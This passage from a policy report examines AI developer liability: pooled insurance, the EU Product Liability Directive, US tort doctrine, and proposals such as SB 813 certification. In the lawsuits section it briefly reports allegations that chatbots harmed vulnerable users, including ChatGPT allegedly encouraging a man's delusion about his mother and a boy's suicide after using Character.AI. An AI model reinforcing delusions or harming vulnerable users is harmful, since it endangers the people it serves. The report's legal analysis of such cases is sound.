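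The nuclear industry's shared layer of insurance would be difficult to copy for AI because it spreads the cost over about 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies develop frontier models. Five companies could match the nuclear fund with a little over $3 billion each, but covering a $1 trillion disaster would require $200 billion from each. Reactors are also licensed and inspected. Capping AI developers' liability without similar oversight would weaken one of the few reasons they now have to be careful.

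### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer pay for death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data caused by a defect, even without proof of negligence. When a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

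The directive covers little of the harm most relevant to this report. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, because that model has not reached the market. Free open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it commercially. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 for lack of agreement, and those claims still depend on each member state's law.

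According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. No state court has settled whether software is a product. Even if it is, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that "strict" product liability has become more like negligence, since a victim who blames a product's design must usually show that a reasonable alternative existed. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that liability could also be too strict, imposing a "perfection tax" on safety measures. If courts treated every failure of a safeguard as a malfunction, adding a safeguard could increase a developer's liability. He would have courts ask instead whether the safeguard performed more dangerously than consumers expected after a proper warning.

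The first group of lawsuits mostly concerns chatbots and vulnerable users. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss a claim by the mother of a boy who killed himself after using Character.AI, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones. The Raine family's suit is one of many against OpenAI. In another, a murdered woman's estate alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her son's delusion that she was plotting against him. Settlements compensate families but don't clarify for other developers what the law requires.

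Legislators have made only minor changes to the liability rules. California now bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because an AI acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right to sue developers on product liability principles. The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, goes further and would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had followed industry practice. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to disclose their precautions against catastrophic misuse, which may give plaintiffs a standard to hold them to.

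Some proposals would reduce developers' liability if they pass outside audits. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injury and property damage. This resembles a negligence rule in which the certifier, instead of a jury, decides what counts as reasonable care. If certification required the $1 billion test, only a developer with more than $100 billion to lose would find it worth paying for. A certifier that required less would attract more customers, and victims would then lose their right to sue in exchange for very little safety.
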